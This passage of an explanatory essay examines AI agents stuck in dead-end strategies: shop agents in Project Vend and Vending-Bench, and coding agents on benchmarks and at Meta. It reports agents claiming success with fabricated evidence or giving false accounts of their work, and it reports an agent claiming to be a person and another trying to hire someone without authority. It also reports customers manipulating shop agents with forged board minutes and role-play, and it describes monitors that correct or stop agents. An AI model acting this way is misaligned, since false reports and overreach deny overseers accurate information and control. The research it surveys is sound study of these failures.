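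The agent also suspected throughout the year that someone was testing it. It recalled from the original paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It interpreted a supplier going out of business as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions.

Fable 5.2 was right that it was in a test, and partly right about the traps, since the benchmark's public description mentions suppliers that close and customers who want refunds. Being right didn't help it much, because an agent whose supplier has closed needs a new one whether or not somebody arranged the closure, and an agent that distrusts everyone may be reluctant to place the large orders that lower prices. Andon Labs thinks this reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score.

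## Anthropic's office shop: a losing strategy made of polite decisions

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the vending business with real stock, money and customers. For about a month, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom under the name Claudius. It never broke down as the simulated agents had, apart from a night and morning around April 1 when it claimed to be a person. It kept ordering stock and serving customers but lost money. According to TIME, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

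### The shop and its tools

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to the instructions excerpted in *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 account of the trial, Claudius owned the business, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change checkout prices and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

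In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders recall building the first version of the shop in about three days, mostly by reusing Vending-Bench's code and replacing the simulated parts. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold well and adjust its stock. Instead, employees asked it for odd things on Slack, and it treated each request as a job to carry out. The founders had wanted it to act more like an entrepreneur, who might stock an item if five other people also asked for it.

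### Discounts, cubes and a can of Coke Zero

Claudius handed out many discount codes to employees who asked for them, and let customers use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Kevin Troy, who stress-tests models at Anthropic, told TIME that employees often succeeded by arguing that it was unfair to refuse them a code when a colleague had one. A shop that values goodwill might well accept that argument once, but each concession strengthens the next customer's case.

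One employee persuaded Claudius that they were Anthropic's leading "legal influencer" and got a 10% discount code to share with followers. When someone mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius gave the influencer a free tungsten cube. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of Anthropic's video about the project, describes the copycats who followed, some of whom also claimed to be influencers. Rewarding people who bring in customers is ordinary marketing, but these customers already worked in the building.

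Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although by one employee's estimate they made up 99% of its customers, so the discount was effectively a general price cut. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3. The shop makes 60 cents at full price, but with 25% off, the customer pays $2.25 and the shop loses 15 cents. To break even with that discount, the shop would have to set its list prices a third above cost.

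The shop lost the most money on the cubes. An employee had asked for one as a joke, the joke caught on, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It ordered about 40 and sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that cube sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was still worth close to $1,000, that day accounts for most of the month's loss, and the discounts on snacks cost little by comparison. The loss on the cubes came from many sales, in each of which Claudius offered a customer a popular product at a price they liked.

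Other pricing decisions were passive rather than generous. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. The price might have seemed reasonable to anyone who knew the wholesale cost but not about the free drinks. Claudius raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius politely replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up about $85 in profit.

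### Ending the discounts and bringing them back

An employee asked Claudius why it gave an employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius had heard the correct diagnosis and agreed with it, unlike Claude in Pokémon, whose blackout strategy rested on a false belief about which side of the cave it was on. But Claudius may have been going along with the employee, as it did with customers who wanted discounts. That would explain why it accepted the argument so easily but barely applied it to the next customer.

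The customers, the products and the reasons kept changing, so Claudius wasn't mechanically repeating itself. But it kept following an unwritten rule, roughly that it should give people what they ask for if it seems harmless. The rule was a dead-end strategy in this shop because customers could ask as often as they liked and tell each other what had worked. If Claudius had followed it more quickly and attentively, it would have sold more tungsten cubes at a loss.

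### Helpfulness, tools and memory

Anthropic speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests. The company also thinks many of the mistakes came from a lack of careful instructions and easy-to-use business tools, and it calls learning and memory substantial challenges.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of several companies, with six models and more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. All of them were very sycophantic, flattering customers and giving in to them, and the examples include OpenAI models as well as Claude. Some gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Forgetting can't explain those discounts if the instructions were in the standing prompt, which a model receives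 at every step.

In the most extreme case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for $50,000 of credit, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of the credit he was buying. A customer had earlier asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs noticed that it seemed to prioritize the scores far above profit.

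Then someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and ended up cancelling orders. It could evidently do the arithmetic, but hadn't while customers were asking for things. Andon Labs found more generally that it helps keep an agent on track to remind it of its profit goal and tell it to consider whether a plan is feasible.

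Helpfulness doesn't explain all of Claudius's decisions, though. An agent focused only on pleasing people would have bought the Irn-Bru. Claudius also refused requests for methamphetamine and medieval weapons, but a small discount doesn't look like something to refuse.

Weak tools are a likely cause of the losses on cubes, since they didn't automatically show Claudius what it had paid. There is less evidence that memory problems explain why the discounts continued. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius may have lost track of its decision to end them, but Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius had put that decision in its notes.

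### New tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also titled *Project Vend*, describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs rebuilt the shop over the following months while it kept trading. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also set reminders for itself and collect payment before ordering.

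The developers also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, and both became more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's chief executive. It set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some of the generosity had therefore shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits, so counting only discounts would make Cash look much stricter than it was.

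According to Andon Labs' founders, Cash would begin by defending the profit margin, then agree to an exception when Claudius explained that the customer was in a difficult situation. Both agents ran on the same model. They sometimes chatted all night, and their messages drifted from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

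A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, did better. Anthropic attributes this partly to the agent having a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The agent even made a profit on some kinds of tungsten cube, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought.

As the second phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business made a modest profit and expanded to New York and London. But the agents were still eager to agree. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

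### Two setups in one newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried the original setup and then the new one. Both ended with everything free, according to Joanna Stern's article, republished by To Vima.

The first version of Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stuck to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited a company rule against charging, which he had made up, and Claudius set all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

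After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it turned down price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist with the Soviet story produced a forged document stating that the business existed to spread fun, along with minutes saying the board had suspended Cash's powers. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up with instructions and conversation, which made it easier to lose track of its goals. That explanation fits the 140 messages but fits the forged minutes less well. The minutes worked by giving the agents a false reason to drop the profit goal, and an agent that remembered the goal perfectly might still have believed them.

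The newsroom was a much harsher test than an ordinary office because the customers were trying to bankrupt the shop. It was also the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two setups. The new setup held out for a time, but its customers already had a week's practice.

### Which change mattered most?

Anthropic counts the forced procedures among its most effective changes, with good reason. They applied just before Claudius named a price, which is when it used to go wrong. An agent that has looked up the cost of a cube can still offer a discount, but it does so knowing the cost. Cash, by contrast, heard about concessions from Claudius, who usually argued for them.

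The trial couldn't show how much the procedure contributed, because Anthropic introduced it along with better models, new tools and stronger prompts, and kept changing the setup throughout. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. Separating these effects would have required running the old model with only the new price check, and with customers who were still keen to haggle.

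The newer models probably account for part of the improvement. In the 2026 interview, the founders report that Claudius, by then on a later Sonnet model, had become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict boss. Cash had moved on to running new projects.

### Later shops

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune that the office machine had done so well within six months that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, but he also spoke openly about what still went wrong. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked a similar agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead, much as the Journal's reporter had forged her minutes,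 and Vendo rejected it.

Vendo struggled with the number of requests instead. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson thinks the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that Luna's initial $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. The shop had few customers, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Excessive generosity doesn't seem to be the cause of the losses this time.

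Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it. It also sometimes forgets its own decisions. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that someone first had to remind it of a policy it had written. Claudius may likewise have forgotten its decision to end discounts.

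## Coding agents that keep repairing the wrong problem

A coding agent can check its work more easily than an agent running a shop, because it can run the program it has just changed. It still sometimes settles on a wrong explanation of a fault and writes one repair after another based on that explanation. Each repair may be good code, but none can work if the fault lies elsewhere.

### From bug report to patch

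The agent starts with a description of a fault and a repository, which holds all of the project's code. It searches for the code responsible and often writes a short script to reproduce the fault. It then edits the code and runs tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and edits again. At the end, it submits its changes, known as a patch. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and identified this cycle of generating, testing and repairing code as one of five building blocks that developers combine in different ways.

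*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents' attempts to fix SymPy, a mathematics library that gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. Two of them, OpenHands and Prometheus, reproduced the fault and concluded that it came from the way one function handled symbols. When Prometheus tested its edit, the code began calling itself endlessly, so the agent added more code to stop that. OpenHands's edits produced new error messages that were less and less related to the original fault, and it wrote extra code for those too. OpenHands's own tests eventually gave the output it expected, but its patch failed the project's test for division.

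These error messages came from the agents' own edits, so fixing the errors could at best return the program to where it had started, even though responding to an error message is normally the right thing to do. The third agent, SWE-agent, suspected that the code was using whole-number division where it shouldn't, added a check for that, and solved the task.

A diagnosis can also be partly right and still lead to a dead end. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. All 19 failed to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that takes three lines to fix and that human reviewers had expected to take less than 15 minutes. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting and keeps a record of the original. When the user saved the figure, Matplotlib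 saved the doubled setting. Loading the figure doubled it again, so a setting of 200 became 400, then 800.

The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it edited four other files to prevent it. The correct fix leaves the doubling alone and saves the original number. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that no agent solved, though their fixes were similarly short. The best agent located the right file in all 12, but in 10 it repaired the wrong part of the program or misjudged how much to change. The patches generally passed the tests that the agents had written, because a test based on a mistaken diagnosis tends to check the wrong thing.

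### When runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when runs start to fail on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. A run passes only if the computer is in the right state at the end. The study compared three closed models from American companies (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four models with openly available weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Each model worked in three harnesses, OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2. Discarding incomplete runs left 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs had failed.

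Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and cited supporting evidence. Two people then independently reviewed every failed run and settled the final labels. They marked the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure but wasn't necessarily the agent's first mistake. They also marked the first visible sign that something was wrong and the point of lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course.

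The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, lock-in at around step 12 and the first visible sign at around step 16. In about 39% of failed runs, the decisive error and lock-in came at the same step, leaving no time to recover, while in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to save the work to the repository and learned that it wasn't in one. The pages themselves may have been fine, and a single command to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake at the start.

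The annotators placed lock-in at step 6 of this run. But files in the wrong folder can usually be copied to the right one, so the agent could presumably have recovered much later. Zhao and colleagues define lock-in by the absence of any observed recovery and don't claim that recovery was impossible.

They attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to information that the agent had, or could easily have got, but ignored, forgot or misread. Only 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or ability. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as GPT-5 did with its folder.

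Gemini 2.5 Pro made such an assumption when it had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It first tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with an administrator's powers, but the terminal couldn't find sudo. The agent then combined two commands, one to create the folder without sudo and a second to create a user group with sudo. The same error appeared, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. But the terminal would run the second command only if the first succeeded, so the error was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent created another folder in its home directory and confirmed that its permissions were correct, although the task required the folder to be at the original location.

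### What the agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the other 82%, the agent carried on without making real progress. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps doing:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
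| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used up the most steps repairing the wrong problem. In these runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the cause, and it kept trying plausible repairs. A rule against repeating an action would have missed many of these repairs, because each could be new.

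Agents that repeat themselves may also have misdiagnosed the problem. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes how Google's model Gemma got stuck 14 times on an OCaml programming puzzle. Its algorithm was correct throughout, but errors in the code kept it from running. For several turns, Gemma alternated between resubmitting exact copies of two earlier versions. Once it named the actual error, it fixed the code without changing the algorithm and passed every test.

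The 82% figure is less bad than it sounds, because lock-in is visible only in hindsight, and an agent that doesn't know its run will fail has good reason to continue. Making mistakes didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a recovery. But part of the difference arises because a successful recovery stops as soon as the agent is back on course, whereas a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or runs out of steps. About half of the successful recoveries also took at least 5 steps, so a limit of 5 would have cut many of them short.

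Visible signs of trouble, such as error messages, appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed ones included a response before lock-in.

This probably exaggerates how much less attentive the failing agents were. In failed runs, the first visible sign often came after lock-in, when a response no longer counted. Successful runs have no lock-in, so those agents had until the end of the run to respond. Still, visible signs appeared at similar rates in failed and successful runs, so it is unlikely that the successful agents simply received more warnings.

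Failing runs were also hard for another model to recognise in progress. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when it knew just the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Each page of GPT-5's website, for example, would have looked sensible to someone watching the run.

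The models in the study date from 2025, and the combinations of model and harness passed 19% to 45% of the tasks. Current models fail much less often at tasks of this kind, so the counts may not apply to them. Within the study, misused information was the most common cause of decisive errors in all 21 combinations, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures.

### Claiming that the repair worked

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and fabricated evidence for it. This is more than the 15% in the table because the table counts each run only under the activity that took up most of its remaining steps, and agents often fabricated evidence alongside other unproductive work.

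Fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of these cases, most often on the same step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failure leads agents to fabricate success, rather than the reverse. The order of events supports this, but when both start on the same step, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped repairing the fault, which gives an annotator a reason to place lock-in there.

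An agent can make a false report without fabricating anything. OpenHands had its own passing test for its wrong SymPy patch, and Gemini had checked real permissions on a real folder. Such an agent may report success because all the evidence it has gathered supports that conclusion. Asking it for evidence would expose an invented result more easily than a real test of the wrong thing, so the person checking needs a test that the agent didn't design.

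### Five untested edits to schemars

The agents in these cases tested their work and still misjudged it, but in a case from *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agent didn't test at all. To collect runs for training data, the researchers had the model GLM-5.1 attempt each of 300 programming tasks five times. One task was issue 304 in schemars, a library for the programming language Rust that generates descriptions of data formats.

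Schemars relies on settings from another library, Serde, and keeps a list of the ones it should pass on. The issue involved a setting called `rename_all_fields`. The agent failed in all five attempts. Each time, it made a one-line edit to the list and went back to reading files without testing the change.

Each attempt started afresh, so no false note or summary carried over, yet the model made the same edit five times. In the wider collection, failed attempts at the same task also often changed the same files, despite starting with a clean history. For each pair of failed attempts at a task, Li and colleagues divided the number of files that both changed by the number that at least one changed. The average was 0.841, where 1 means that both changed exactly the same files.

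The attempts may have overlapped in the right file. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that agents edited the correct files in 59% to 81% of failed SWE-bench runs, depending on the agent and benchmark version. The overlap shows that the attempts were similar, but not that the agents were looking in the wrong part of the code.

For the next round, Li and colleagues used a program that had access to the five failed attempts but didn't show them to the agent. The program checked for an edit followed by several reads or searches with no test. When this pattern appeared in a new attempt at the schemars task, the program prompted the agent for eight possible next actions. The agent's default was to read more files, but one alternative was to run the project's relevant tests.

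The program briefly tried both actions from the same starting point. Reading produced no evidence about whether the edit worked, while the tests ran and passed. A model then compared the two results, without knowing which action had been the default, and chose to continue from the test run. The agent's final patch solved the issue. Four of the five new attempts succeeded.

The agent evidently knew how to run the tests, since it proposed doing so without seeing any record of the earlier failures, but by default it wouldn't have run them next. It is less clear how the tests helped. They passed, so they can't have directly shown that the edit was wrong or incomplete. Running them may have broken the agent's habit of reading, or given it a working way to check later changes. Li and colleagues trace only one of the four successes in detail, so the others may have had a different cause.

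Such a turnaround was also rare. All five original attempts had failed on 212 of the 300 tasks. With that history, the new attempts solved 16 of those tasks, while the same procedure without it solved 15. Only 26 of the 1,060 new attempts at these tasks succeeded, four of them on schemars.

More testing and revision can also make code worse. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) required models to keep revising short programs whether or not the programs needed it. Even when the models could see how the current version had run, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision and only 67.3% after two. Yet 84.7% had been correct at some point, so some models found the right repair and then undid it.

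In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave a model programs that already worked. The model broke 34 of 135 when the record it was given came from an outdated version of the program, but only 4 of 135 when the record was current. An outdated error message describes a fault that no longer exists, so even a careful repair can only change correct code. Claude had similar trouble with its notes in the Cinnabar mansion, where pressing a switch could make an accurate note about a corridor wrong.

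### Does a longer run mean the agent was stuck?

Majgaonkar and colleagues studied three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. SWE-agent had the smallest gap and OpenHands the largest, averaging 98.6 steps in failed runs and 54.1 in successful ones. The researchers suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation spent on attempts that will fail.

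Rombaut points out that the three agents ran on different models. This makes it hard to say why OpenHands had a larger gap than SWE-agent. It doesn't undermine the basic finding, because each percentage compares an agent's failures with its own successes.

Task difficulty is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, whether or not it succeeds. Given 100 of each, it solves 90 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. Its successful runs average 30 steps. Its failed runs average 55, because most of them are on hard tasks. The failures are 83% longer even though the agent never gets stuck.

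Mehtiyev and Assunção could examine this directly because nearly every agent in their study had attempted every task. Each agent's failed runs were again longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

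This doesn't show that taking more steps helps. The agents that succeeded on a given task tended to be the stronger ones, and in this study the stronger agents read more code before editing and spent more of their steps on testing. To separate difficulty from ability, researchers would need to run one agent many times on the same task and compare its successful and failed attempts, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task.

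Very different runs can also take almost the same number of actions. On one task in Django, a framework for building websites, Claude Sonnet 4 took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36 in the same harness. Claude read the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 also found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors and it never ran the project's tests.

A newer model may take more steps simply because its user has asked it to think harder. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs, including many by 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at Claude Code's lowest effort setting and 54.4 at its second-highest, which the paper labels xHigh. Most of the extra actions went into exploring and reading code.

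Badertdinov and Golubev also counted the actions after an agent's last edit to the program or last passing test, whichever was later. This unproductive tail was slightly shorter at the higher setting, which suggests that the agent wasn't merely idling for longer. But the measure counts any edit that goes through without an error as productive, so an agent that kept editing the wrong part of the program until the end would have almost no unproductive tail.

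### Loops and wrong diagnoses in everyday work

Benchmarks give the agent a fixed task and nobody to talk to. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday work at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent, and describes a system for interrupting agents that misbehave. It reports loops in 5.21% of about 43,000 runs, counting repeated tool calls, repeated edits to the same file and long reasoning that led nowhere. The rate was 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. A language model identified the loops, and some of the runs it flagged were probably false alarms.

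Both of those Claude models came out in 2025. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2026 on 300 benchmark tasks. It measured a narrower kind of repetition, in which an agent reruns the same tests without having changed its patch. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did this on about 50% of the tasks, and a simpler harness with MiniMax-M3 did it on 83%.

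These rates are far higher than Meta's because one unnecessary test run is enough to count. The repetition accounted for at most 5.4% of the average cost of a task. On one Django task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same error about a missing module, but it still produced a correct patch.

Hu and colleagues found several reasons why agents repeated tests. Some agents didn't know how to run a project's tests, and others had lost part of the output and needed to see it again. In the cases closest to repairing the wrong problem, the agent kept reconsidering the same diagnosis and rerunning the tests, although it already had enough information to move on.

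Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied developers' own records of 20,574 sessions, the latest from April 2026. They found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 11.6% of them, the agent had misread the code or the state of the system. In 22.6%, it had given a false account of its own work, such as by saying that a repair had succeeded when it had not. Episodes of all kinds became less common over time, but false accounts made up a growing share of them.

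The records show a resolution for only 9.3% of the episodes, and in 91% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. The second figure understates how well agents correct themselves, because the study includes only mistakes that a developer objected to. If an agent misdiagnosed a fault, ran a test and corrected itself before anyone noticed, the episode wouldn't be counted.

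## What gets a stuck agent moving again

A developer who notices that an agent has gone wrong can tell it, but nobody watches every step of a run that lasts for days. So developers have built software that corrects a stuck agent or ends its run. They have also tried better harnesses and newer models, and some now let the agent rewrite parts of its own harness.

### Correction from outside

In Wink, a system that Nanda and colleagues built at Meta, a separate language model reviews the record of a run every few steps while the agent keeps working. The reviewer checks whether the agent is departing from the user's instructions, reasoning without making progress (which includes loops) or repeatedly misusing its tools. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's next input.

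In one run, the user had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code by hand. Wink's correction named the tool and the right setting, and the agent then used the tool. If an agent is stuck rereading an unchanged file, the correction might be to stop and use the copy in its history.

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. According to a language model acting as judge, the agent recovered in 90.93% of the runs with one correction and 79.07% of those with several. For reasoning problems, the rates were 94.29% and 73.78%.

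Part of this difference comes from how the researchers grouped the runs. An agent that doesn't respond to the first correction will probably trigger a second, which moves its run into the other group. Combining the groups gives a recovery rate of 84.9% overall and 79.6% for reasoning problems.

The judge counted an agent as recovered if it made clear progress and didn't repeat the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps. That would be too short a window for Pokémon, where Claude could leave a wall alone for far longer and then come back to it. The judge also overcounted recoveries somewhat. The researchers checked a few dozen of its verdicts by hand and found that about one in seven of the recoveries it had reported was wrong.

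A recovery rate also doesn't show how many agents would have recovered without help, and some recovered before a delayed correction reached them. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran another experiment. Wink reviewed 711 runs without correcting them and 759 with corrections switched on. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks in the first group and 15.14% in the second, a reduction of a little under a fifth.

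This effect is much smaller than the recovery rates suggest, but it understates how often a correction works because Wink can't prevent the first lapse in a run, which counts equally against both groups.

In a 15-day trial on half of the live traffic, developers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. These gains are modest, but they were measured across all sessions, including the many in which nothing went wrong. They don't show whether the finished code was better.

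Four members of the team also sorted a random sample of the runs by hand. The most common kind of recovery, at 39%, was escaping an infinite loop. Another 26% of recoveries followed a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. These percentages are shares of recoveries, so they don't measure how often Wink ended a loop.

Of the agents that didn't recover, 37% had ignored the correction, the most common reason. Another 22% ended the task too early, and 19% ran into faults in the tools or the programming environment. A reviewer can't do much about a broken tool, but an agent that ignores good advice may need a stronger form of intervention.

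A reviewer can spot a loop without knowing the right answer, but a dead-end strategy is harder to catch. The critics in the Claude and Gemini Pokémon runs sometimes endorsed false beliefs. Wink's reviewer has the user's request as the user wrote it, which helps it notice when an agent drifts from the task, but it has nothing comparable to help it notice when the agent has misdiagnosed a bug.

### Ending the run

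When an agent ignores corrections, the remaining option is to stop it, but an agent on its way to a solution can look much like a stuck one. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 60 programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The 10 failed runs accounted for 32% of the cost. Nine of them hit the same error more than once, but so did 36 of the 50 successful runs. Stopping every run at its first repeated error would have saved about half the total cost but lost 72% of the successes.

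A fixed step limit doesn't work for every project either. On Matplotlib, failed runs averaged 45 steps and successful ones 20. On Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, the averages were 36 and 31, so any limit low enough to stop most of the failed runs would also have stopped many successful ones.

TokenEconomizer, a system for reducing the cost of coding agents, uses a rule to flag possible loops and a language model to judge them. After every tool call, the rule checks for repeated errors, many errors close together or an unusually long run. The length limit for each project is 25% above the length that 90% of its earlier successful runs stayed within. If that length is 40 steps, the rule flags a run after 50. The rule costs almost nothing to check because it doesn't call a model.

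Once the rule flags a run, the judge reads a digest of the last 24 actions. The digest lists commands, edited files and error messages but leaves out the task and the contents of the files. If the judge is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the harness sends the agent a message with a description of what it has been repeating and a request for a materially different approach. The run ends only if the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck.

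The harness also has a limit that the judge can't override. At two and a half times the usual threshold, or 125 steps in the example, it ends the run if the agent has made repeated or scattered edits, produced at least six error outputs, and repeated an earlier error in at least a fifth of its failures.

On one Sphinx task, Opus 4.8 edited the same file 11 times in 18 steps without running a test. After receiving the message about this, the agent looked at the existing tests, ran them, saw them pass and finished in 31 steps. Without the guard, the same model took 42 steps and edited the file 18 times. On a task from another project, xarray, the harness stopped the agent after 25 steps. The unguarded agent had run for 32 steps and failed.

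The complete system cut costs by 18.4% to 30.9%, depending on the model and harness. Most of the savings came from removing unused tools from the prompt and adding useful facts from earlier tasks. The loop guard alone cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. With the guard, Sonnet's success rate rose from 74.7% to 76.2%, while Opus's fell from 74.0% to 72.6%.

The guard may have caused some of the fall by stopping runs that would have succeeded. Each time Opus went through the 277 tasks in the main experiment, the guard stopped about 10 runs, and Opus solved about four fewer tasks than without it. If the stops caused the whole fall, about four of those 10 runs would otherwise have succeeded.

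That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The guard also sent messages in about 29 runs, and some of those messages may have distracted the agent. Besides, the success rate varied by about half a percentage point between repetitions. With Sonnet, the guard stopped about eight runs, and the agent solved four more tasks.

Taken at face value, Opus's results mean that the guard makes each attempt 5.4% cheaper and 1.4 percentage points less likely to succeed. The guard is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about four times the average cost of an attempt. For many bugs, a fix is probably worth far more.

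The message is less risky than stopping the agent, but it can also do harm. Opus 4.7 often left Pokémon puzzles it could have solved by staying, and telling such an agent to try something different could make it leave solvable puzzles even more often.

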